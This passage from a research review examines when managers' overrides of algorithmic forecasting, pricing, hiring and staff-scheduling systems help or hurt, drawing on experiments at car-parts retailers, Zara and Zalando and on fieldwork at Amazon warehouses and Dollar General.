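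These experiments do less to answer the objection about stakes. Human resources professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned an average of €6.00, and a bad choice had no further consequences for them. To study higher-stakes decisions, researchers have to look outside the laboratory, where they have less control over what people see. According to The Parliament Magazine, child welfare experts corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. Green and Chen describe judges in Kentucky and Virginia who often overrode recommendations to release defendants and relied less on the risk scores over time. These officials did not passively accept the algorithms' advice, but frequent overrides do not show that the overrides were right.

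Many line managers also get no feedback, so an experiment without it may be more realistic. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they couldn't tell whether their own decisions or the AI's were good, and asked for guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance, but the effect of even one change to a rota can take years to measure.

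A more serious omission is private information. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their systems the same facts about applicants that the professionals saw, so nobody could correct a recommendation using something the system did not know. Wilson and colleagues' participants knew only what was in the applicants' résumés. Managers may do much better when they know about the street market or the colleague who was training two new starters. These experiments mostly measure whether people can find errors by rechecking the same information, which is probably the hardest way to find them.

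The researchers also chose the target, and participants had little reason to question it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were filling a software engineering job, but he asked them to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. A recruiter who believed good engineers must also work well with other people, and chose accordingly, would have lost marks.

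## Company records of what happened when managers overruled the system

Company records show what managers do with private information, which most of the experiments left out. These managers know their suppliers, staff and customers, and the firm gains or loses money when they overrule the software. But many of them are buyers or pricing specialists, whose work differs from running a shop.

### Why overridden and accepted cases are hard to compare

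Managers override the system in cases that look unusual to them. Those cases would often have turned out differently from the rest whatever anyone decided, so comparing overridden decisions with accepted ones is misleading, a problem researchers call selection.

Suppose the invented shop opens on 50 Saturdays a year. On 40 of them, the system's rota is right and the shop loses no sales to long queues. On the other ten, a street market brings a crowd, and the system's rota would lose $2,000 of sales each day. The manager adds staff on those ten days and cuts the loss to $500 each day. The records will show an average loss of $500 on the Saturdays she overrode and nothing on the ones she left alone. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that each override cost $500 of sales, when it saved $1,500. An analyst who compared total sales instead could overrate her overrides, because the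 crowd would raise sales on market Saturdays even if the extra staff had stood idle.

To avoid this, researchers need similar cases in which some overrides took effect and others did not. A firm can let managers overrule the system as usual, then carry out their changes in a random half of its stores and ignore them in the rest. Managers should not know which half they are in, or they may stop proposing changes they expect the firm to ignore. Without an experiment, researchers can sometimes make a similar comparison using a firm's own rules, such as a schedule that installs the system in branches on different dates for reasons unrelated to their performance. This is less reliable, because the early branches may differ from the later ones in ways that nobody recorded.

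Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only the overrides managers chose to make. If they accept a bad recommendation, it takes effect in both halves and does not affect the comparison. These studies can therefore show whether overrides helped on balance, but not how many errors managers missed.

### Two experiments with car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software forecast demand in each store and flagged poorly selling products for removal. The buyers who decide what the stores stock could veto a removal, and they rejected more than half of the software's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

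For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' vetoes in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The test covered more than 30,000 products. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall loss came from mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of products.

Losses on other products can outweigh a large gain on a few. Suppose new products bring in 5% of the profit. A 23% gain on them adds 1.15% to total profit. Overrides lowered the retailer's total profit by 5.77%, so those on other products must have lowered it by about 6.9%. If the retailer had allowed overrides only on new products, it would have kept the 1.15% gain and avoided the 6.9% loss.

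The buyers probably did well with new products because the software had no sales history for them. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it with parts ordered directly from the manufacturers, who therefore learn early which parts are in demand. The researchers' interviews showed that buyers and suppliers often discussed this demand.

A later experiment at an American car-parts chain had a more favourable result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied buyers who could change the demand forecast that an algorithm used to calculate stock. The buyers' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

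The buyers may have done better in the later experiment because they corrected an input to the system, whereas in the earlier one they replaced its decision. A buyer may know that a part is about to sell well without being able to work out how many each store should hold. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the software and the choice of products, and neither compared the two kinds of override directly.

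The gain was also very uneven across products. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 buyers. Kesavan and colleagues show in a web appendix that the fifth of products with the highest gross margin accounted for 97% of the benefit. Among products between the 20th and 40th percentiles of gross margin, the buyers' changes reduced profit. Yet among established products, the buyers changed the forecast almost as often in the low-margin half (79% of products) as in the high-margin half (82%).

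The appendix also tests whether the buyers knew something the system did not. Any change to a forecast has some variance of its own, so a change unrelated to the system's error makes the forecast noisier. It reduces the noise only if it tends to be positive when the forecast is too low and negative when the forecast is too high, by enough to outweigh the variance it adds. In symbols, if *ε* is the system's error and *η* is the buyer's change, then:

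var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 × cov(*ε*, *η*)

The buyers' changes added a variance of about 2,361, but their covariance with the system's errors was about −2,065, so the variance fell by roughly 1,770 overall (2,361 − 2 × 2,065). Kesavan and colleagues take this as evidence that the buyers had private information, because correcting a constant bias in the system would not have reduced the variance. People with private information can still make a forecast worse. If the covariance had been only −1,000, the buyers would have known something useful, but their changes would have increased the variance overall.

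### Markdowns at Zara

Fashion retailers cut prices at the end of each season to clear stock. Zara adopted a system in 2008 that forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. The system raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a pilot in two countries. Zara then introduced it elsewhere but left the final decision to the manager responsible for each country.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed records from seven Zara clearance sales between 2010 and 2013. In the first sale, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the system's recommendations, compared with 46.4% for countries run by franchises. When managers overruled the system, they often cut a price it had recommended leaving alone.

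Before the system arrived, managers usually cut a price when the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. They also cut prices so that two groups of products cost the same, which left them one fewer price to set each week. Selling everything at a lower price can bring in less money than selling part of the stock at a higher one. A shop with 100 coats takes €4,000 if it sells 80 of them at €50, but €3,500 if it sells them all at €35.

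Managers seem to have kept their old habit. In countries where Zara owned the stores, they were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week the stock would take to sell out. They also departed from it more often when they had more prices to set, whereas franchise managers showed a weak tendency to depart from it less often.

Zara changed the system's screen twice to draw managers' attention from stock to revenue. The first change displayed the revenue measure the system was maximising, and had no significant effect on adherence. The second added a reference point so that managers could tell whether the figure was high or low. With both changes in place, adherence among franchises rose by 9.5 percentage points. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that overall revenue also rose.

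This evidence explains why managers overrode the system better than it shows what the overrides cost. Zara did not block any overrides, and the study treats the recommended price as the better one partly because the pilot had gone well, so some of the managers' price cuts may have been right.

### Price overrides at Zalando

In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked overrides at the European online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm there sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who follow one part of the range closely, can override it, but only to lower a price, and they choose the same discount for every country. Pricing managers then approve these changes in batches that may contain thousands of products, checking only whether the total discount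 suits each country.

Zalando first tested the overrides it expected to perform worst. For each one, it forecast the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, then ranked the overrides by the difference. It ran the experiment on the bottom half of this ranking, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the overrides for randomly selected product groups without telling the category managers.

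The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked all overrides in the randomly chosen groups, regardless of their forecast ratings. The table shows what happened to the products that managers had wanted to discount.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worst-rated half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
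| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: worst-rated half | +14% | −21% | +10% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: best-rated half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The best-rated overrides were clearly worth having, since profit on those products fell by about a third without them. The average effect across all overrides is much less certain. The standard error is 8.5 percentage points, so the true effect of blocking them could be anywhere from a 29% fall in profit to a 4% rise.

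Blocking the worst-rated overrides raised profit by 237% in the first experiment but by only about 10% in the second, although both tested the same kind of override. The second result was not statistically significant, which Huelden and colleagues attribute to a smaller sample. Sample size cannot explain the whole gap, because even the upper end of the second estimate is only about 30%. The 237% is measured against a small base profit, since with the managers' discounts one half of those products would have made a profit and the other half a loss. The managers' discounts were also larger in the first experiment. Both results suggest that the worst-rated overrides did harm, but neither reliably shows how much.

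Part of the harm probably came from giving a product the same discount in every country. When Zalando blocked the overrides, discounts on the same product varied more between countries.

Zalando could use its ranking to block only the overrides that look harmful. Frankel's model sets a minimum average score, but this approach would judge each override separately, using the company's own forecast. If the forecast is wrong about a new fashion and the manager is right, her override may get a bad rating because of the forecast's error.

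### Stock orders and job tests

Xu's *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* describes store managers who receive automatic recommendations on when and how much stock to order. The managers delayed recommended orders, rushed to place orders the system had not recommended, and tended to increase quantities. They disagreed with the system more when its forecasts were more precise, and followed it more readily when demand was hard to predict and their own judgement would have been most useful. The study calls this a "compliance trap". It probably happens because managers trust their own judgement when demand seems easy to forecast and want help when it doesn't.

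The pattern resembles the behaviour of Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters, who did worse when they had better advice. It also means that a firm cannot assume its managers override the system only when they have something to add.

The main evidence on hiring is *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Hoffman, Kahn and Li. They studied a test that rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. The 15 firms in the study adopted the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

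Managers could still make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which suggests that they did not use this freedom well. However, the freedom to make exceptions was not assigned at random. A manager in an unpopular workplace might lose staff quickly and also have trouble persuading green applicants to accept a job, which would make her exceptions look worse than they were.

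### Overriding the rota

The invented shop's manager would learn most from research on labour scheduling. In *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022) began studying an AI tool that forecasts demand in shops and schedules their staff. Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024) includes this research and describes how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding the tool. This is a weaker claim than saying that overrides usually increase productivity. The latest version of the study is a 2026 working paper, cited in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*.

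The rest of Kwon's dissertation suggests when this might happen. One chapter finds that inconsistent work schedules can make staff late or absent more often, and another discusses how flexible schedules might raise productivity. A rota that changes every week may match planned staffing to customers very well, but it fails if the person due at eight arrives at nine. A manager who knows that someone has to take a child to school can give that shift to a colleague. The new rota may fit the forecast slightly less well, but the shop gets more of the hours it planned.

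Productivity usually means output per hour of work, and a firm that judges overrides by it alone can reward the ones that lose money. Suppose the invented shop sells $60,000 a week using 600 staff hours, or $100 an hour. The manager adds 20 hours at $18 each, and sales rise by $1,500. With a gross margin of 30%, the shop gains $450 and pays $360 in wages, so the override earns $90. But sales per hour fall to about $99 ($61,500 ÷ 620). If she had instead cut 20 hours and lost $1,500 of sales, the shop would have lost $90, even though sales per hour would have risen to nearly $101.

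UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school, reports that when managers at the retailer Belk began overriding its automated schedules about half the time, gross profit rose by 2% within a few months. This compares profit before and after the change, so a good season or a new product range could also explain the rise. Gross profit normally excludes the wages of shop staff, so if the overrides added hours, the figure may not include their cost.

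High override rates can also be a sign that managers disagree with the system. At Amazon's warehouses, managers repeatedly overrode staffing software that clashed with their own judgement, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

Some overrides only correct for bad data. Kwon, Moreno and Raman examine this problem in a 2025 working paper on how inaccurate inputs affect an AI scheduling tool. Suppose an employee starts an evening course but the system still lists her as free on Fridays. It gives her the Friday shift, and her manager moves her. The records count this as an override, although the manager does not disagree with how the system schedules people.

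Suppose software fills 250 shifts a week at a shop, and outdated records lead it to assign 4% of them to people who can't work them. The manager has to change those ten shifts, and she changes another 15 on her own judgement. If the firm tested her overrides by blocking them all, ten shifts would have no one able to work them, and the firm would probably conclude that managers are much better at scheduling than the software. If it corrected the records first, it would be testing only the other 15 changes, which might be good or bad. An experiment on overrides therefore measures the quality of the firm's data as well as the quality of its managers, unless the researchers separate the two.

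### Why the results differ

Private information explains the largest share of the pattern. The car-parts buyers did well with new products in both experiments. In the later experiment, their changes cut the average squared error of forecasts for new products from 5.98 to 2.35, but left it almost unchanged for established products.

It does not explain every success. Zalando's algorithm works within limits that prevent sudden changes, such as a maximum weekly price change, but managers can exceed them. Huelden and colleagues think this is why some overrides did so well. In those cases, the company's own forecast also showed that a bigger discount would pay, but the algorithm was not allowed to offer it, so the managers' advantage came at least partly from having more freedom.

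Private information also helps only if people recognise when they have it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which participants tended to average their own prediction and the algorithm's with the same weights every time. As a result, they relied on the algorithm too much when they had information the algorithm lacked, and too little when they had nothing to add. The car-parts buyers who changed about four-fifths of forecasts, whether or not the changes helped, may have been doing something similar.

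What feedback measures may matter more than how soon it arrives. Car parts sell slowly, with annual stock turnover close to one, so a buyer may wait a year to learn whether a veto was right. Zara's managers saw new sales figures every week but still kept to their old rule. Those figures were misleading because a price cut nearly always sells more clothes, and the original screen did not show how much revenue the managers had given up. In an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, which the special issue also summarises, the share of managers who left hiring to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when they learned how well they had hired.

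Badly designed pay cannot explain the overrides at Zara either. The system maximised revenue, and managers' bonuses rose in proportion to the revenue they generated, yet managers rejected roughly half of its recommendations. Other incentives, such as reputation, might still matter. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which people may override an algorithm because following it would make them look less able. In this model, unskilled workers should always follow the algorithm, while skilled ones should sometimes overrule it, so an override can make someone look skilled. None of the company experiments varied managers' pay or reputation, so they cannot show how much either contributes to overrides.

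The quality of input data is the least tested explanation. The car-parts experiments are consistent with it, since buyers did better when they corrected a forecast than when they vetoed a decision. But the two cases differed in too many other ways to show that data quality was the reason. A retailer could test this directly by correcting staff records in a random half of its stores and checking whether overrides became less valuable there.

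### Whether the measures capture the strategy

These studies mostly test whether managers can correct a system that misses its target. When a manager departs from the target to serve the company's strategy, the override counts as a success only if the study's outcome measure includes the benefit, and each measure leaves something out.

| Study | System and date | Main measure | What it can miss |
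|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, Kahn and Li | Job test, before 2018 | How long hires stayed | How well they worked |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Stock removal, before 2020 | Profit over 12 months | Customers lost for good |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Stock ordering, probably before 2023 | Profit | Customers lost for good |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca | Clearance prices, 2008 | Adherence and clearance revenue | Shoppers who learn to wait for sales |
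| Huelden and colleagues | Online prices, early 2020s | Profit and revenue over about two weeks | Later sales of unsold stock |
| *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* | Stock ordering, undated | Adherence and stock performance | Service and store reputation |
| Kwon | Staff scheduling, by 2022 | Labour productivity | Service and staff well-being |

The date for the later car-parts experiment is an estimate. Submissions to the journal issue that published it closed in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched. All the systems forecast, score or calculate, and most predate the widespread use of language models. None is an AI agent, so the results are weak evidence of how well managers would overrule one.

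Profit is usually a better measure of managers' changes than the system's own target. In the later car-parts experiment, the buyers' changes were especially profitable for products from large suppliers, although they did not make forecasts for those products significantly more accurate. A firm that judged the buyers by forecast accuracy would have missed much of their contribution. This is possibly because running out of a profitable part costs more than having one too many, so a small improvement on such parts can be worth more than a large one on others.

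Even profit depends on when the firm measures it. When Zalando blocked the worst-rated discounts, it sold 65% fewer of those items over the next 15 days. If it later had to discount the unsold clothes heavily, it would lose part of the gain in profit, and a category manager's worry about surplus stock would be more justified than the experiment suggests. The choice between profit and revenue also depends on the company's strategy. A company trying to win customers from a rival might accept lower profits for a year, and would then judge the same discounts differently.

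For staff schedules, the omissions also affect the team. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership proposes measuring schedules by how consistent they are from week to week, how much notice and control staff get, and how tiring the sequence of shifts is. It measures control by how often managers grant requests for time off or changed availability. A manager who grants such a request after the system has drafted the rota has to override the draft. If head office tracks only adherence, the override will count against her even though it gave her staff more control.

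Overrides can also show that an algorithm's target needs changing. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention several other studies in which people departed from an algorithm because it left out important costs or incentives. Once the designers understood why, they improved the algorithm. Blocking the overrides would have hidden the omission, because the system would have kept scoring well on a measure that excluded those costs.

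## Interviews and fieldwork with managers in warehouses, shops and offices

An override normally leaves a record, but managers can correct a system without touching the software, for example by quietly arranging overtime. Researchers learn about such workarounds mainly by talking to managers or working beside them. These studies can describe what managers do when they distrust a system and why they keep quiet about it, but they involve too few people to show how common a practice is.

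### Amazon's warehouses in Poland

For *The Algorithm's Middlemen*, Miszczyński, Pieczka and Klimek (2026) interviewed 26 managers from two Amazon warehouses in Poland, 14 of them in 2018–2019 and 12 in 2023–2025. Eleven were at level 4 of Amazon's hierarchy, which includes new area managers and junior human resources staff. Seven were experienced area managers at level 5, and eight were operations managers at level 6, who oversee shifts and departments.

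Software in these warehouses assigns tasks, tracks each worker's speed, errors and breaks, and predicts how much work will arrive. Amazon also uses a shift's combined rate to assess the shift's manager. Miszczyński and colleagues describe how managers respond using the political scientist James C. Scott's idea that people who cannot safely object in the open resist in small, hidden ways. They identify three practices, which they call data bending, affective buffering and performative compliance.

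Almost all the managers distrusted the forecasts, and data bending begins with this distrust. One operations manager described three or four systems for predicting deliveries and unloading that gave conflicting results, and said a crystal ball would do as well. Some managers kept private spreadsheets to allow for factors the official systems left out, such as the weather. The Polish warehouses often serve German customers, so after weeks of summer rain in Germany, managers expected a rush of orders. They called the temporary staff agencies and prepared overtime.

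Another operations manager said the error rate "can be 40 or 50%", a claim the study does not check against Amazon's figures. It could mean that a forecast may miss by up to half, so that a prediction of 100,000 items is followed by 50,000 or 150,000. It could also mean that up to half of all forecasts are wrong, perhaps by only a few thousand items each. The team took more leave or worked overtime to match the work it expected, without telling senior managers, and explained any departure from the plan with a plausible story. The manager did not try to prove the forecasts wrong.

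Affective buffering means softening the system's data before it reaches workers. One manager tried not to open a conversation about productivity with a figure, and preferred to ask whether something had broken and why the worker had not reported it. In the manager's example, the worker was still told they were 20% slower than others on the line, but also got a chance to explain. Another manager would disregard a poor report if the worker's computer had failed. A third quoted Amazon's official code, the "Leadership Principles", to reject bad appraisals and argue for promotions.

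Miszczyński and colleagues mostly describe these acts as care, but some could be unfair. One manager assigned work partly on the assumption that older people would struggle with the small print on a scanner but could load packages into a container. This would be unfair to an older worker with good eyesight and a bad back. Even managers who liked the approach found it hard to sustain, and one said the extra work and explaining made it impossible in the long run.

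Performative compliance means showing agreement in public while doubting in private. Managers lead short scripted meetings at the start of each shift and after lunch to praise milestones and announce the next target. They also hand out tokens, nicknamed "Bezosy" after Amazon's founder, which workers can exchange for gadgets. One manager disliked the tokens but feared that withholding them would look like a lack of engagement with the team.

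The same habit keeps faults from reaching senior managers. One manager asked two or three questions at the end of a meeting and was reprimanded the next day for making the site look bad. This manager said French and British colleagues spoke openly on calls with other European sites about what they could not do, but the Polish site's managers were not allowed to. Another manager had learned to keep quiet when nobody more senior raised a problem. Their caution is understandable. One interviewee had joined a team of about ten and was the only one left after layoffs and resignations, and another had lost the support of human resources after siding with employees too often.

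### What a hidden correction conceals

Local managers' hidden corrections keep the warehouse running, but the people who could repair the system may never hear about them. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* concludes that central managers see no breakdowns and assume the system is robust, when local managers have been making up for its errors. This is a reasonable inference from what local managers said, but Miszczyński and colleagues interviewed no one above level 6, so they could not ask central managers what they knew.

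Suppose a forecast predicts 100,000 items, enough work for 100 people. The manager expects 130,000 and arranges overtime equal to another 30 people. All 130,000 items arrive and go out on time. Anyone at headquarters who compares the forecast with the actual volume can still see that the forecast was too low, but the manager has prevented the 30,000 late items that would have led someone to check.

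The manager has also hidden how she knew. If rain in Germany was the reason, adding weather data to the forecast might help every warehouse that serves German customers. While that knowledge stays in her spreadsheet, it helps only her department, and only until she leaves. If she is wrong and only 100,000 items arrive, she has paid 30 people who weren't needed, and she can explain that away too. Headquarters doesn't learn from her decisions, whether they turn out right or wrong. If she overrode the forecast openly, she would at least leave a record, as at Amazon's American warehouses, where reports from 2026 describe managers overruling staffing software.

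Managers' silence does more harm when the target is wrong. A forecast can be checked against the actual volume, but there is no separate measure of how well people worked to check a productivity ranking against. Several of the Polish managers doubted their targets in this way. One thought that the results did not distinguish merit, and another said that some metrics contradicted each other, yet managers had to make all of them "show green" on the boards. If managers quietly ignore a bad metric while keeping it green, headquarters can find out that it measures the wrong thing only if they explain the problem.

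Miszczyński and colleagues suggest that if many managers repeatedly use the same workaround, the company may eventually adopt it as a procedure or change the metric, but they do not report a case of this. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026), a study with 37 managers of digital labour platforms, examines the similar question of whether workers who resist an algorithm unintentionally strengthen it.

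### A staffing budget at Dollar General

Telling head office about a problem does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. For *Consumer Redlining and the Reproduction of Inequality at Dollar General*, Vargas (2021) worked undercover for six months as a sales associate in one of the American discount chain's shops. She also visited the 18 other shops in the district and interviewed 50 employees, from cashiers to a corporate manager, in 2015 and 2016.

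A program called Atlas calculated how many paid hours each shop could have each week and drafted a rota. Store managers generally agreed that sales mattered most in the calculation, but they did not fully understand it. Those who scheduled more hours than Atlas allowed risked sanctions. The store manager was the only salaried employee, so the manager covered the gaps when there were too few paid hours. One former store manager said he had averaged 80 hours a week.

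A store manager in Missouri said her district manager often called to demand cuts in hours after she had finished the schedule. Extra hours were harder to get. One district manager said an exception typically needed approval from a regional director, two ranks above the store manager, who could see the queue.

At the shop where Vargas worked, the store manager repeatedly asked for a second cashier at busy times, when one cashier might take $7,000 to $8,000 in a shift, but his superiors refused. Higher sales should have increased the budget for staff hours, so he then had staff promote special offers and impulse purchases. Most customers had little money to spare, and the shop never got a second cashier.

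Dollar General had information about the results. In December 2014 the shop's customer satisfaction score was 22.2%, compared with a district average of 54.2%. When 12 customers telephoned within two days to complain about the queue, the district manager told all employees to operate the tills from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. The shop had two working tills and usually two people on duty, so the rule left nobody to stock the shelves, and it lasted little more than a week.

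Sales are a poor guide to how much work a shop has, because customers who spend little still take time to serve. Suppose two shops each sell $5,000 of goods a day, but the average customer spends $20 in the first and $10 in the second. The first shop then serves 250 customers and the second serves 500. At two minutes per customer, the first needs about 8 hours of till time and the second nearly 17. A budget based only on sales would give them the same number of staff.

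Vargas found the worst conditions in three shops in very poor neighbourhoods, which also had the district's highest proportions of black residents. She calls this pattern "consumer redlining", meaning that a chain gives worse service in such areas than in richer, whiter ones. A labour report would not show it, because each shop could be keeping to its budget.

The Atlas budget seems to have met the wrong target, but it is less clear whether it worked against the company's strategy. One district manager described low pay and tight control of labour as the business model. A corporate manager said that the company's showpiece shop in Tennessee, which had enough staff to look immaculate, ran at a loss. The same manager said that low staffing led to worse service and greater losses of stock. Vargas did not measure whether more staff would have raised profit. Dollar General may have accepted dirty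 shops to keep costs low. If so, its store managers had to meet a standard of service that the company had decided not to pay for.

Her shop had the lowest satisfaction score in its district, so conditions there were probably worse than in most of the chain. But a colleague said the shop had gone through four store managers in six years and conditions had never improved, so it is unlikely that one bad manager was to blame.

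### Managers as Amazon's American workers describe them

Workers at Amazon's American warehouses describe managers with much more power. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied these workers over two years through three online communities and interviews with 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states. The researchers did not work inside the warehouses or interview any managers.

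If a worker's scanner records no activity for several minutes, the system logs "time off task". The worker then has to explain the gap, and the manager decides whether to excuse it. One worker said that more than two hours of unexplained time leads to instant dismissal. Another said the system had wrongly recorded an hour of work as a break. This worker credited a decent relationship with management for avoiding trouble, and thought others might not be so lucky. The manager adds facts that the system lacks, as reviewers are supposed to do, but may more readily believe workers she knows well.

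Managers also control some of the system's inputs. A worker who brings empty containers to colleagues scans nothing, so the software cannot record the work, and a manager has to enter it by hand. One worker said managers used their access to "hide hours", which raised the recorded number of items handled per hour.

Suppose a department handles 12,000 items in 100 hours, or 120 an hour. If its manager reassigns ten of those hours to another category, the rate rises to 133 although nobody has worked faster. A planner who trusts the new figure will allow 90 hours for the next 12,000 items, and the department will be short of staff. The claim rests on a single worker's account, but managers are unlikely to volunteer this kind of hidden correction. In the Polish study, managers described their own workarounds, most of which helped the warehouse or its staff.

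### Pretending that AI succeeded

In some offices, managers do work themselves and credit it to the software. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) draws on interviews with 50 middle managers, which Enriquez began in spring 2025. Managers feared for their jobs, so they complained less and went along with executives' requests to use AI even where it had little value. When an AI tool failed to produce a coherent draft, some wrote an error-free one themselves and pretended that the tool had produced it.

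The Polish managers concealed a system's failures by making up for them. These office managers went further and credited the system with their own work. If a manager spends four hours on a report and says that AI wrote it, her superiors may reasonably expect the next one in an hour, and they may buy the tool for other teams.

The tool failed at its own task because it didn't write a usable draft. Executives can create a second problem by tracking how actively teams use AI, because a team can score well by running a tool every day and throwing away the output.

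Enriquez's evidence is thin. Her article is a short opinion essay, and she does not explain how she found her interviewees, where they worked or how many had pretended. She also cites a survey of white-collar workers, reported in *The Wall Street Journal*, in which executives rated generative AI's performance much more highly than workers did. This gap could arise because middle managers pretend, or because executives use AI for different tasks.

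### Little power upwards, much power downwards

Vargas concludes that automated scheduling undermined store managers' authority. Cheon and Erickson found workers whose records depended largely on their managers' discretion. These findings mostly concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| Study | Who described the managers | What managers could change | What they could not change |
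|---|---|---|---|
| Miszczyński and colleagues | Managers | Overtime, leave and how to treat a worker's low rate | Central forecasts and metrics |
| Vargas | Workers and managers | Their own hours and who worked within the budget | The shop's total paid hours |
| Cheon and Erickson | Workers | Whether idle time counted, and some labour records | Unclear, since no managers took part |
| Enriquez | Managers | How they did the work and whether they credited AI | The pressure to use AI |

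Managers had little control over the numbers they received from above but considerable control over how those numbers affected individual workers. Polish managers who could not question a forecast could still excuse a worker's low rate. Even Dollar General's store managers had power over their staff. A sales associate in Chicago told Vargas that when workers complained to the district manager, the store manager heard about it and cut their hours.

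The researchers' choice of interviewees makes the difference look larger. A manager and a worker can give different but accurate accounts of the manager's job. The manager will probably mention the forecast she cannot change, while the worker will mention the warning she could have withdrawn.

Managers therefore interpret the system for their staff, explaining its figures and deciding which ones to take seriously. But they seldom manage to explain to the system's designers what is wrong with the figures, either because they keep quiet, as in Poland, or because their superiors refuse, as at Dollar General.

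### Sector, unions or system design

The type of business does not explain the differences well. Amazon's Polish and American warehouses do similar work, yet the two studies emphasise opposite sides of the manager's position. Dollar General is a retailer, but its managers, like the Polish ones, had to bear the consequences of figures they could not change.

Miszczyński and colleagues argue that weak unions and few formal ways to challenge metrics push Polish managers to hide their corrections. Their most direct evidence is the manager's remark that French and British colleagues at the same company spoke more freely. But this is one person's comparison, based on a few calls, and the difference could have other causes. Amazon uses Poland as a cheaper alternative to western Europe, so a Polish site may feel more pressure to look perfect, or this site may just have had an intolerant boss.

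It is also uncertain whether a stronger union would protect managers, since unions often represent only the workers under them. Miszczyński and colleagues recommend that unions also represent middle managers. None of these studies compared workplaces with strong unions to otherwise similar workplaces with weak ones.

Worker representatives can also influence a system through negotiation. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski (2024) describes managers, engineers, data scientists, workers and their representatives negotiating a system's goals, what data it collects and how the company uses that data. Krzywdzinski concludes that conventional companies can automate management decisions only within narrower limits than platforms can. A manager who objects to a target might find allies in such negotiations, especially if workers dislike it too. Those allies would be less help if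 the target harmed only the company's strategy.

How a company designs its system, including the rules around it, best explains the evidence. Wood (2021), cited in *Algorithmic Management*, an article published by the Weizenbaum Institute, argues that most algorithmic management depends on input from human managers and that ride-hailing apps, which automate much more, are a rare exception. When Amazon's software cannot distinguish a lazy worker from one held up by a broken conveyor belt, the manager has to decide, which gives the manager power. Store managers using Atlas can only fill gaps in the rota, because the system calculates the weekly total of paid hours.

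This explanation also accounts for differences within a single company, which sector and union strength cannot. An Amazon manager may be able to clear a worker's idle time but have no influence over the forecast. At Dollar General, company rules limited store managers as much as the software did, because senior managers threatened sanctions and let only the regional director grant exceptions. The company could have let store managers add a few hours without buying new software.

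Still, it is easy to explain a handful of cases after the fact. A retailer could test this explanation by letting a random half of its store managers exceed the budget by 5% without asking, then checking whether they reported fewer gaps in the rota and whether service or profit improved.

For *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece. The workers connected their concerns about new technologies to the company's culture, its business model and their relationships with managers. A company may therefore gain little from giving managers the right to correct a system if those managers expect a reprimand for doing so.

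### Whether the managers were right

None of these studies measured whether managers' corrections were right. People tend to remember the times they outguessed head office. One Polish manager recalled joking with colleagues that when senior managers predicted no work there would be a lot, and vice versa. A manager who departed from the forecast 40 times in a year and did better than it 18 times could recall 18 successes even if the software was more accurate overall.

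The managers may also have misunderstood what the system already included. The one who complained that Seattle had not noticed the effect of rain on German orders may not have known what data the forecasters used, and may have counted the effect of rain twice.

Recruitment adds to the doubt, because Miszczyński and colleagues found managers through informal networks and referrals from interviewees, which they acknowledge can attract unusually frustrated people. They also looked for managers who did not fit the pattern, and compared the accounts with internal documents and dashboards. Those checks make it less likely that the managers invented their stories, but do not show whose forecasts were better. The researchers chose Amazon's Polish warehouses as an extreme case and do not claim that managers elsewhere behave the same way.

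To protect the managers, the study does not give the date of each interview. The claim of a 40 or 50% error rate could date from 2018 or from 2025, and Amazon may have changed its forecasting in between. Interviewing managers and workers at the same sites would at least let researchers compare their accounts. *Lost in Automation?* (2025) uses this design, with 51 interviews at three Spanish dark stores, which are small warehouses that prepare online orders and are closed to shoppers.

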